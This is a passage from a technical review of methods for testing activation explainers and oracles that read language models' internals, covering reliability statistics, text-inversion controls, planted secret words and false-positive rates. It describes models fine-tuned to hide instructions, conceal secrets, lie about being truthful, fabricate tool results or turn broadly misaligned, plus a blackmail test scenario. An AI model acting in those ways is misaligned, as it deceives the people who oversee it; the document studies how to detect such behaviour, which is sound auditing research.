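| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at about 0.93, but the coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74. Using five runs barely raised it, while using four ratings spread over two wordings and two models raised it much more. Kishore chose the underlying variances, so these numbers illustrate the method and don't predict what a study of explainers would find.

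The question wordings in such a study have to measure the same construct. "Does the model suspect a test?" and "Does the scenario look artificial?" measure different ones. Researchers can cross token positions with transcripts only at shared landmarks, such as the start of the assistant's turn, because token 300 in one transcript has no counterpart in another. Otherwise they have to treat positions as nested within transcripts.

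Estimates are also rough when a facet has few levels. In Zhu's simulations of studies with three wordings, a comparable coefficient averaged 0.87, but the middle 90 percent of studies ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which take few resources to add. Training seeds require far more resources, since reinforcement learning for one NLA on a 27-billion-parameter model took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A team that can train only one explainer can treat it as fixed, but its conclusions then apply to that explainer alone. Reading thousands more transcripts wouldn't remove this limit because, as Messing shows, variance from an untested facet does not shrink as the number of cases grows.

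### Correcting a correlation for noise

Random error in two measures leaves their covariance unchanged on average but increases their variances, which pulls the correlation toward zero. Spearman's correction for attenuation, which Rouder and colleagues examine, reverses this:

$$r'_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

The observed correlation is $r_{xy}$, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the two reliabilities. Suppose readings of suspicion correlate 0.42 with a measure of cautious behavior, and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.8:

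$$r'_{xy} = \frac{0.42}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.8}} = \frac{0.42}{0.69} \approx 0.61$$

Error-free scores would correlate at about 0.61, which is useful to researchers who want to know how closely the two properties are related. An auditor has to work with the noisy readings, so the relevant correlation is 0.42.

The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. When Rouder and colleagues simulated realistic psychological tasks with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10 percent were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Taking more readings of each transcript is safer. If the readings' errors are independent, averaging four of them raises a reliability of 0.6 to 0.86, and the expected correlation with caution rises from 0.42 to about 0.50. Adding transcripts without taking more readings of each one makes the estimated correlation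 more precise, but it remains too low.

The formula also requires the errors in the two measures to be unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that measurement error can inflate a correlation as well as reduce it, and that correlated errors need a different correction. Suppose the same language model grades both the readings and the behavior, and it gives higher scores to dramatic transcripts. This shared bias could produce the entire correlation of 0.42 even if the readings and the behavior were unrelated, and the correction would then raise it to 0.61.

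Reliability estimates have to include error from wording and seed. Agreement between samples from one oracle under one wording leaves out both, so it usually overstates reliability and makes the corrected correlation too low.

### Repeatable readings can still be wrong

Jo also gave the oracle activations from unrelated prompts, on topics such as philosophy and recipes, and asked it the walk-or-drive question. It answered "drive" in 19 of 23 clear cases. An answer can evidently repeat because it is the explainer's default, even when the activation has nothing to do with the question.

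Varying the wording and the model does not expose a bias that every combination shares. In the simulated ratings, Kishore made all the language models give longer texts higher scores. The analysis counted this bias as signal, and the averaged ratings still correlated 0.88 with human ratings. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between machine and human scores with text length.

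*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), by Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, gives an example with real data. In the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation, 348 respondents provided both a written submission and survey answers. A large Qwen model rated each submission from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainable AI. Five independent runs agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities above 0.99. But the ratings' correlations with the same respondents' survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

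Noise in the survey answers can't explain the low correlations. Even if the answers had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for that would raise the largest correlation to 0.25. The ratings also failed to separate the three topics. Ratings for rights correlated almost as well with survey answers about explainability (0.16) as with answers about rights.

However, the model was instructed to rate whether a text talks about safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were. Organizations may also write differently for the public than they do in a questionnaire. Relative to other respondents, business associations expressed more concern in their submissions than in the survey, and public authorities expressed less. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth, so their result shows that the ratings can't replace the survey answers, not that the ratings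 are meaningless.

The staged details in the blackmail scenario could lead every retrained copy of an NLA to call it constructed, whether or not the target model suspected this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim about the input text is somewhat more likely to be true when it repeats across neighboring tokens, but they did not test this for claims about what the model believes.

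## Ruling out the input text and the explainer's own knowledge

A reading can be repeatable and correct without being evidence of the target model's knowledge. The explainer may have recovered the input text (text inversion) or used facts stored in its own weights.

Researchers hope to get privileged information, meaning information about the target that can be learned from its internals but not from its input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, use a stricter definition that also excludes anything an ordinary prompt could elicit from the target. They tested Patchscopes and the trained LatentQA decoder.

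### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues began with a benchmark from earlier work on explainers. The target reads a short passage about a subject, such as a country, and the explainer has to give a related fact, such as its currency. Other categories cover the origins of foods, athletes' sports and positions, the makers of products, and the constellations of stars. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the passage and the question as text. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

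| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes came last even though it had one attempt for every layer of the model and needed only one of them to be right.

The decoder and the text-only model had equal averages for Llama, but their scores differed on some tasks. The decoder did significantly better on athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and sports (0.84 against 0.76), and significantly worse on the origins of foods (0.45 against 0.58). It was therefore not just reproducing the text-only answers, but its leads are weak evidence of privileged information because the text-only model tends to write longer replies, which the 20-token limit penalizes. The experiment shows that this benchmark can't distinguish an explainer that reads the target's knowledge from one that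 reads the target's input, so it leaves open which the decoder was doing.

### Turning activations back into text

Text inversion is a plausible explanation only if the activations preserve enough of the text. Li and colleagues tested this by training separate models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct an input from its activations at layer 15. An inverter given the activations of every token reproduced the text almost verbatim, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Given only the last token's activation, the best inverter scored 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the gist but replaces the name.

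An ordinary Llama model then answered the benchmark questions from the full reconstructions. Its average accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the LatentQA decoder reading the same layer. In Li and colleagues' figures, the decoder did better on athletes' positions and sports and equally well on constellations, although they write that inversion always outperformed the explainers in this comparison. Inversion could account for most of the decoder's performance. That doesn't prove that the decoder works by inversion, since it never had to write out the text before answering.

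### When the target and explainer know different facts

The most direct test is to teach the target something the explainer doesn't know. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned target models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The target then read only "My name is", followed by a name, and the explainer had to supply the attributes. There were three versions of the facts, and the results for country of origin on Llama were:

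| Version | Example | Text only | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The explainers did well only when someone could guess the answer from the name. Patchscopes' apparent success on the shuffled facts probably came mostly from repeated guessing among a few common answers. Its accuracy was 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, but an ordinary Llama model given the same number of attempts and no activations scored 0.19 on both.

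When Li and colleagues also scored the decoder's answers for the shuffled target against the original, plausible facts, its accuracy for countries rose from 0.03 to 0.94. For example, the target had learned that Aziz came from France, but the decoder answered Pakistan. They conclude that the decoder was relying on its own knowledge. But the target's activations may still have linked the name to Pakistan, because fine-tuning on new facts does not necessarily erase older associations. In that case, the decoder read the activation correctly, and the shuffled facts did not match what the activation contained.

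The zeros for the fantasy facts are also hard to interpret. When asked directly, the target named the right country 86 percent of the time, so it had learned the facts. But the prompt "My name is Gravos Brixuna" contains no question about a country, and the target may not have retrieved one. The decoder would also have had to write "Veloria", a word it had never seen.

Two more experiments removed the vocabulary problem by training the explainer on facts about the fantasy world. The target learned facts about 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and the explainer learned about 160 of them. On the other 40 people, the LatentQA decoder averaged 0.24 and a linear probe 0.25. The researchers then replaced the target with a Llama model that had learned nothing about the fantasy world, and used names that only the explainer had learned. The decoder still averaged 0.27. This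 is the paper's clearest evidence, because these activations can't have contained the facts. The explainer must have recognized the names or guessed from the short lists of answers it had learned.

One result in the appendix, however, suggests that some information did come from the activations. Li and colleagues had the target read a list of someone's attributes ending in "Their name is", then patched its late-layer activations into an explainer that had learned the plausible facts. The explainer gave at least part of the correct name in up to 14 percent of cases when the target had learned the shuffled facts, but never when the target had learned the plausible facts. The researchers attribute the successes to the prompt and to the models' shared parameters, but neither explains why changing the target made a difference. The information from the activations may have been only the word the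 target was about to write.

All of these experiments used models with about eight billion parameters, and the decoder's training data was narrow. Karvonen and colleagues tested their more broadly trained oracles on a new version of the shuffled test with 100 invented people. On the open models, the oracles were about 14 percent accurate, compared with about 5 percent for untrained decoding. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The maximum possible score is unclear because the fine-tuned target models may not have encoded the facts robustly. They answered open-ended questions about these people with over 80 percent accuracy but were near chance on yes-or-no versions.

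Untrained decoding is a weak baseline, however, because training could also teach an oracle to answer in the right format and favor common answers. A stricter test would run the same oracle on activations from the original model, which never learned the facts. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also recovered secrets that weren't in the input text. Reading the prompt or using general knowledge wouldn't easily explain this result.

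### Controls for the rival explanations

These experiments suggest a set of controls, each of which takes away one possible source of a correct answer.

| Control | Procedure | If accuracy stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Give a model the input text and the question | The text is enough to answer |
| No activation | Ask the explainer without inserting a vector | The question or the explainer's knowledge is enough |
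| Shuffled activations | Pair each question with activations from another input | The answer doesn't depend on this input |
| Random vectors | Insert vectors with realistic statistics that no text produced | Any vector is enough to trigger the answer |
| Another model's activations | Run the same text through a model without the property in question | The answer doesn't depend on the property |
| Explainer without the knowledge | Teach the facts only to the target | The explainer's stored facts aren't needed |

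High accuracy is bad news in every row except the last, where it supports the explainer.

An experiment on censorship shows why the no-activation control matters. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, studied Qwen3-32B, which has learned about politically sensitive events in China but refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. An oracle distinguished sensitive topics from ordinary ones every time. But on prompts about Falun Gong and Tiananmen Square, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Training seems to have weakened the oracle's own censorship, allowing it to state facts it had already learned. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends the no-activation test as a standard check.

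A poor score without activations is less informative because explainers always receive vectors during training, and one that gets none may fail because the prompt is unfamiliar. Shuffled activations avoid this problem, but the replacement has to be well chosen. If researchers replaced the blackmail transcript's activations with those from a recipe, the description would change even if the explainer detected only the topic. Activations from another staged scenario that the target model had no reason to suspect would be a harder test.

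A decoder may be incompatible with another model's activations. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder to read Llama activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the benchmark categories, while the Llama decoder scored between 0.41 and 0.84. They acknowledge that inadequate training may explain the gap. Fine-tuned copies of one target are easier to compare. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, the experimenters ask targets with different hidden concepts for a hint, force them all to give the same neutral reply, and record activations over that reply. Since the text is identical, any difference in what an oracle can recover must come from the targets' internal states.

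Researchers should also compare the explainer with its controls question by question. Suppose an explainer and a text-only model each answer 64 of 100 questions correctly, but only the explainer is right on ten of them. Those ten answers may reflect privileged information if the explainer gets them right again when the test is repeated. Jakkli and colleagues used a similar filter when they asked an oracle why a reasoning model was about to abandon its current approach. About 10 percent of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5 percent remained.

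### How AObench handles text inversion

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a benchmark of eleven tasks for activation oracles, and chose its questions to limit text inversion. In one task, the oracle predicts which answer a model would give to a multiple-choice question if someone interrupted its reasoning. In another, the oracle receives activations from identical tokens that followed different text and has to give suitably different answers.

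Jakkli and colleagues had already found that an oracle failed a test of this second kind. They gave Qwen3-32B math problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number, and collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from its reasoning. The oracle gave the same verdict on the complete and incomplete versions in 53 of 54 cases. AObench includes an adapted version of the missing-information task.

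A good score on the identical-tokens task shows that the oracle isn't relying only on the words at the recorded positions. It doesn't rule out text inversion, because the oracle could recover traces of the earlier text from the activations. In some other AObench tasks, such as naming the subject of a problem or the numbers in an equation, the text states the answer outright. The overall score therefore mixes recovery of the text with other abilities, and researchers looking for evidence of privileged information should look at the separate task scores.

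Bauer and colleagues also varied how many activations the oracle receives. When explaining why Qwen3-8B is about to change its approach, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations, it matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had the full text, and with 50 it scored higher. A comparison using only one activation would have made the oracle look worse than the text-only model.

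But the ordinary model had not been trained for the task. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same objective with all the preceding text and no activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence. The result is still a reason to give the text-only model equal training, since the oracle's advantage may otherwise come from its training.

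The choice of metric can also hide a real signal. On a task to detect flattery of the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, because it usually answered "No". But it gave "Yes" a higher relative probability when "Yes" was correct. Ranking the cases by this probability gave a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Explainers built from the target model

Using a different model as the explainer usually makes the explanations worse, though it may seem to solve the problem of shared knowledge. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared explainers trained from the target model with explainers trained from other models. The training answers came from experiments on the target and from existing labels for its internal features.

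In one task, explainers described what activations of a target model, Llama 3.1 8B, represent. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where else in a text the same direction would be active. An explainer built from the target scored 49.7 out of 100, while one built from Qwen3-8B scored 21.1 and one built from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 33.8. An explainer built from the older Llama 3 8B, whose activations are nearly the same as the target's, scored 49.3. Explainers generally did better the more similar the activations of the models they were built from were to the target's.

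In the other two tasks, explainers predicted how Qwen3-8B's answer would change when the researchers either replaced an activation or removed a hint from a multiple-choice question.

| Explainer | Replaced activation, exact match (%) | Removed hint, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Built from Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Built from Qwen3-8B, activation withheld | 59.9 | Not applicable |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |

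Without the activation, the Qwen explainer scored about four points lower but still beat the Llama explainer, which did receive the activation. Both had the input text. In the hint task, neither explainer received any activations, yet the Qwen explainer scored 25 points higher than the Llama explainer. Much of the benefit of building an explainer from the target therefore comes from their shared weights, which lead both models to process the text in similar ways. This similarity helps the explainer predict what the target will do, but it isn't evidence that the explainer read the activation it was given.

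It also complicates the text-only control because, as Bauer and colleagues point out, a copy of the target that reads the same text can compute much the same activations itself. The text-only Llama model that matched the LatentQA decoder may therefore have used knowledge specific to Llama. Researchers can test for this by adding a text-only control from a different model family. If both text-only models answer correctly, the answer is available to readers in general. If only the copy of the target does, the answer may depend on how the target processes the text.

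### When recovering the text is useful

Text inversion isn't always a failure. Researchers can see from the input what the target model received, but not what information it still carries at a particular layer and position. Bauer and colleagues argue that oracles would still be useful for finding this out even if a text-only model matched them on every task, though they would then be no better than that model for monitoring. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* openly uses inversion. Its inverter turns the final token's activation into text without seeing the question researchers want to answer, so the question can't influence the text.

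This argument is sound for claims about what an activation retains. If an explainer recovers Kyle's affair from an activation taken thousands of tokens after the transcript mentions it, that detail is still available in the target model. The text-only control is irrelevant here, since the affair is in the text. Researchers still need shuffled activations and a no-activation test, because an inverter fills gaps with plausible content, as one did when it replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium.

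The claim that the target suspects a test also has to pass the text-only control, because a model given only the blackmail transcript might describe the scenario as constructed too.

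## Testing the explainer where the right answer is known

Controls can show that an answer came from the activations, but not that it is correct. Checking correctness requires an outside standard, which psychologists call a criterion. They might compare a new depression questionnaire with psychiatrists' diagnoses. Language models have no equivalent diagnosis for a state such as suspicion, so researchers usually create the criterion themselves. They put a word, fact, goal or concept into a model and check whether the explainer finds it. This gives them an expected answer, although it is less certain than it seems.

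### What researchers know after planting a feature

| Source of the answer | What researchers know | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word trained into the target | The word, and that the target gives hints about it | The word is active at the layer and token they read |
| Concept injected as a vector | Which vector they added, where and how strongly | The vector stands for the intended concept |
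| Fact or goal added by fine-tuning | The training data and the target's later behavior | The target holds the fact or goal in a general form, beyond the sentences it practiced |
| Labelled attribute of a text, such as its author's age | The label | The target works out the attribute as it reads |

Researchers can also generate texts from templates so that they know every fact in them, though this mainly tests claims about the input.

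Training a word into a model does not put it into every activation. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B to keep secret words, then used an activation oracle to read the models' activations at different depths. The oracle named the right word 6 percent of the time halfway through the network and 41 percent of the time three-quarters of the way through. In a smaller Gemma model, of the three depths tested, it was most accurate at one quarter. The oracle had trained on all three depths but may still read some better than others. Someone who tested only the middle of the larger model would have thought the oracle was nearly useless.

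A probe can identify a hidden word even if the activation doesn't encode it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested probes on 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each hiding one of five words. The probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even while the copies answered unrelated questions. But the training and test examples came from the same copies, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the copy instead of the word. The paper also took the average change that fine-tuning had made to the activations and converted it into the model's own word probabilities. The hidden word ranked high when a copy was giving hints, but on unrelated questions, some copies did little better than a shuffled baseline. An oracle that fails to name the word on unrelated questions may therefore be reporting the activation correctly.

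Injected vectors give researchers more control over where the feature is, but a vector may not represent the concept they intended. Bazzani and Mossing computed theirs by contrasting 64 pairs of passages for each concept. They dropped the xylophone concept because adding its vector did not make the target model talk about xylophones. Without this check, they would have marked the explainer wrong for missing a concept that the vector did not represent.

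### The secret-word task

The task comes from the party game Taboo, in which a player helps others guess a word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about one word, such as "gold" or "cloud". The word never appeared in the training data. They prompted each copy with "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", recorded activations from the whole prompt, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

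The oracle can't get the correct answer here by copying the prompt, and it would rarely guess it. Torrielli and colleagues point out that without activations the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so the oracle could be right at most one time in twenty. Their study, which is mainly about attaching confidence scores to oracles' answers, combined 20 words, 100 prompts to the target and three questions to the oracle, giving 6,000 samples for each of four oracles. They scored each oracle both on the word it wrote and on which of the 20 candidate words it gave the highest probability.

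| Target model | Free answer (%) | Choice among 20 words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 65 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43 | 55 |

Almost all the wrong free answers contained none of the candidates. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or nothing. On these samples, choosing among the candidates recovered the word in a third to a half of cases, so a poor free answer doesn't mean the oracle failed to detect the word. But the higher scores apply only to an auditor who already has a short list of possible secrets. Torrielli and colleagues also picked the best layer for three of the oracles by checking accuracy on the task, which requires knowing the correct answers.

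The prompt matters as much as the layer. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, a standard oracle named the hidden word 93 percent of the time from activations recorded while a cooperative copy was giving a hint. However, an oracle that recovered the hint "it lights up the night sky" could guess "moon" from that alone. Recovery remained strong when the experimenters made the cooperative copies write uninformative text, which is better evidence that the oracle detected the word itself. It was weaker for copies trained to refuse questions about the hidden word.

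In the same experiments, training an oracle on activations from a planted model, such as the "leaf" model, made it worse at finding that model's word. For the cooperative copies trained only on the game, the standard oracle recovered 94 percent of the words, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35 percent for oracles trained on a copy with the same word. A probe could still find the word inside the oracles trained on the same word, and undoing their training in the middle layers made them more likely to output it.

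A likely reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the word, because it was present in every training activation but no training answer mentioned it. An NLA could conceivably develop a similar problem. Its reconstructor can learn any component that is the same in every activation, so having the verbalizer describe that component would not improve the reconstruction.

### Hidden instructions and bad advice

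Karvonen and colleagues tested two other kinds of secret. In one, Llama 3.3 70B received an instruction in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and had learned to follow such instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier internal method. In the other, models had learned to treat the user as male or female while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle beat the earlier internal methods on this task too. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, it did at least as well as the best method that relies only on conversation with the model. For each task, the researchers wrote two questions for the oracle and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

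Their audit of misaligned models shows how planting can go wrong. They made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, or bad medical advice. Earlier work had found that such training can make a model misaligned in general, to the point of recommending self-harm or expressing a desire to take over the world. The researchers planted bad advice in all six models, but half of the new training data was ordinary conversation, and only one model became noticeably misaligned outside its subject. That model, Qwen trained on financial advice, gave misaligned answers to 18 percent of general questions.

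For the audit, the target processed a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle received the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the first ten tokens, and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent used ten of the oracle's descriptions to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5. The average score was 2, the same as for an existing method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent recognized the subject, such as finance, but did not recognize that the advice was bad.

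Karvonen and colleagues argue that the maximum score was effectively 2 because most of the models weren't generally misaligned. This seems too generous, because the rubric awards 3 points for naming the subject and hinting that something is off about it, and they report that the models' bad behavior stayed within that subject. The result supports the claim that oracles can find what a model was fine-tuned on, but not that they can tell harmful from harmless training.

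### Bazzani and Mossing's tests for autoencoders

Bazzani and Mossing assembled a broader set of tests for NLAs that describe Qwen3-8B's activations. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the descriptions and decides what they imply.

| Test | Known answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | The word trained into each model | 20 models with 100 prompts each |
| Injected concept | The vector added at layer 12 | 58 concepts in 48 documents |
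| Age of a blog's author | One of three age groups | 901 posts |
| Period of a book | One of three periods from 1700 to 1920 | 996 excerpts |
| Writer's native language | One of nine languages | 849 essays |
| Influence of a hint | Whether the answer changes when the hint is removed | 438 influenced and 438 uninfluenced answers |
| Silent fabrication | The requested information was unavailable | Built from 62 tasks |

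The three author attributes require no fine-tuning of the target. Bazzani and Mossing chose attributes that would help a model predict the next word but that a chat model has probably not learned to report, and removed texts that gave the answer away. To check that Qwen couldn't report them well, they asked it for each attribute in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen did better when it read the NLA's descriptions than when it read the text. Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone, so the text does contain clues. The test therefore measures whether an NLA can reveal information that Qwen encodes but doesn't report. But untrained Qwen is a weak text-only control, so the verbalizer may still make some of the inferences itself.

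In the hint test, Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. Sometimes it picks the marked option but answers correctly when the researchers remove the mark, and sometimes it gives the same wrong answer either way. The judge has to identify which case occurred using the NLA's description of the activation at the last square. The researchers establish the right answer by running Qwen with and without the mark, which makes this test more demanding than a similar one in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked only whether the squares marked correct answers. Neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved the scores. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may carry little information about what Qwen would have done without the hint.

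Silent fabrication, the test with the broken tool, most closely resembles an auditor's problem. For each case, the researchers took 48 descriptions of activations around the invented value and counted those that clearly indicated a fabrication, with phrases such as "mock license records". About 1 percent of descriptions of honest transcripts also met this standard. Qwen certainly made up the value, because the real one wasn't available. But it may not represent the value as made up, so a description that doesn't mention fabrication isn't necessarily wrong.

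These tests also show that the choice of layer or position can hide a planted feature. Concepts injected at layer 12 showed up more reliably when the NLA read layer 12 or 18 than when it read the later layer it was trained on. Some of the secret words also showed up more reliably at earlier layers. A version that received layers 8 to 35 together was better at finding both the concepts and the secret words.

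Averaging activations over many tokens, which reduces the work of reading long transcripts, had opposite effects on two tests. The explainer recovered secret words steadily less often as the averaging window widened, because the word showed up mostly at the token that opens the assistant's turn and averaging diluted it. It detected fabrications more often until the window extended past the invented text, because the signal was about equally strong throughout that text. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for therefore can't choose one best window. With longer training, all scores rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds, but the score for identifying a book's period later declined.

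### Counting hits and false alarms

An explainer that flags every model would score well on a test that includes only models with planted behaviors, so the test should include clean models too. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which is about detecting hidden backdoors rather than explaining activations, the detector raised 12 false alarms on 48 clean models. A test on backdoored models alone would have missed these errors.

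Such a test measures the explainer's sensitivity, which is the share of planted models it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of clean models it flags. In a hypothetical example, researchers train 20 models to suspect that they are being tested and 20 others by the same method but without the suspicion. They take 50 readings of each model and flag it if suspicion appears in at least ten, a threshold they chose earlier using different models.

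| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted models | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Clean models | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Sensitivity is 15/20, or 75 percent, and the false-positive rate is 2/20, or 10 percent. With so few models, both are rough estimates. The 95 percent intervals (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) run from 53 to 89 percent for sensitivity and from 3 to 30 percent for the false-positive rate. Even if none of the 20 clean models had produced a false alarm, the true false-positive rate could still be 14 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 2 percent, the researchers would need to test about 150 clean models and get no false alarms.

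The false-positive rate matters most when the feature is rare. In this example, 15 of the 17 flagged models had the planted feature. Suppose instead that the same explainer audited 1,000 models and only 10 had the feature. It would flag about 7 or 8 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 clean models, so only 7 percent of the flagged models would have the feature.

The clean models should include the unaltered original, which shows what the explainer reports by default. But the original counts as only one clean model, even if the explainer reads it 20 times. If only the planted models are fine-tuned, the explainer could succeed by detecting fine-tuning of any kind, so the clean models in the example went through the same training without the suspicion.

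Another check is to score explanations against a decoy, a feature the model is known not to have. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. An oracle described each model's activations, a language model that wasn't told the quirk guessed it from the descriptions, and a judge that was given the quirk scored the guess. To measure how often judges gave credit by accident, the researchers had each judge score guesses about models with a different quirk, so the submarine judge scored guesses about cake models. At one layer, their upper estimates for the rate of accidental matches ranged from 2.7 to 6.4 percent, depending on the pair of quirks. At another layer, they found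 no accidental matches. Nearly all the accidental matches came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. When the researchers applied the same check to sparse autoencoders, the best score for the Italian-food models was 0.070, which may not reflect a real signal because scores for the wrong quirk could plausibly reach 0.075.

When the answer is one of a fixed number of options, researchers can correct for chance directly, and Bauer and colleagues report chance-adjusted scores for each task in their benchmark. A common adjustment is:

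$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

An NLA that identified a book's period half the time would get an adjusted score of 0.25, since chance is one in three. The same accuracy on the nine native languages would give 0.44.

Many readings of a few models can create false precision. If the researchers in the invented example had treated the 1,000 readings from their planted models as independent, and 75 percent had expressed suspicion, the interval would have shrunk to 72 to 78 percent. But readings of the same model tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians estimate how many independent samples such data are worth with this formula:

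$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of samples, $m$ is the number per model, and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between models. Torrielli and colleagues' 6,000 samples include 300 for each word. If $\rho$ were 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 99 independent samples, and the margin of error around an accuracy of 41 percent would grow from about 1 percentage point to about 10. The 0.2 is hypothetical, but accuracy in their experiments differed by a factor of ten between words. They therefore repeated their comparison of confidence methods on random resamples of whole words, keeping each word's samples together. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals for their oracle results ignore this kind of dependence, so they are probably too narrow.

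An explainer can also do well on average and still fail on some models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an oracle to detect when eight fine-tuned models with hidden goals falsely said that they had answered truthfully. At a threshold set for a 2 percent false-positive rate, the oracle caught 13 to 99 percent of the lies told by each of seven models, but only 6 percent (18 of 282) of those told by the eighth. The experimenters set the threshold separately for each model, which an auditor could do only with answers from that model already known to be honest.

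### Whether narrow fine-tuning makes the test too easy

Most planted features come from fine-tuning on many examples about a single subject, which may leave unusually strong traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on random web text and averaged the differences between their activations on the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the differences revealed its subject. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, Patchscopes translated the differences into words such as "Culinary". Adding the differences to the same model's activations made it answer a request for a joke with baking instructions. An agent with these clues and five exchanges with the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases,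 compared with 39 percent for an agent with 50 exchanges but no clues.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the relevant component of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the cake documents and similar training texts, while two got better at predicting ordinary web text. Broad training for chat left little or no trace of this kind. So an explainer that finds a planted goal may be detecting a constant signal that a goal acquired in ordinary training would not produce.

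They propose mixing unrelated text into the training data. One unrelated document for every ten weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. However, the model may then fail to learn the intended feature, as happened in part with a small Llama model that learned the false facts less well. Karvonen and colleagues had followed this advice. General conversation made up 90 percent of the training data for their secret-word and gender models, so those results are unlikely to depend entirely on narrow training.

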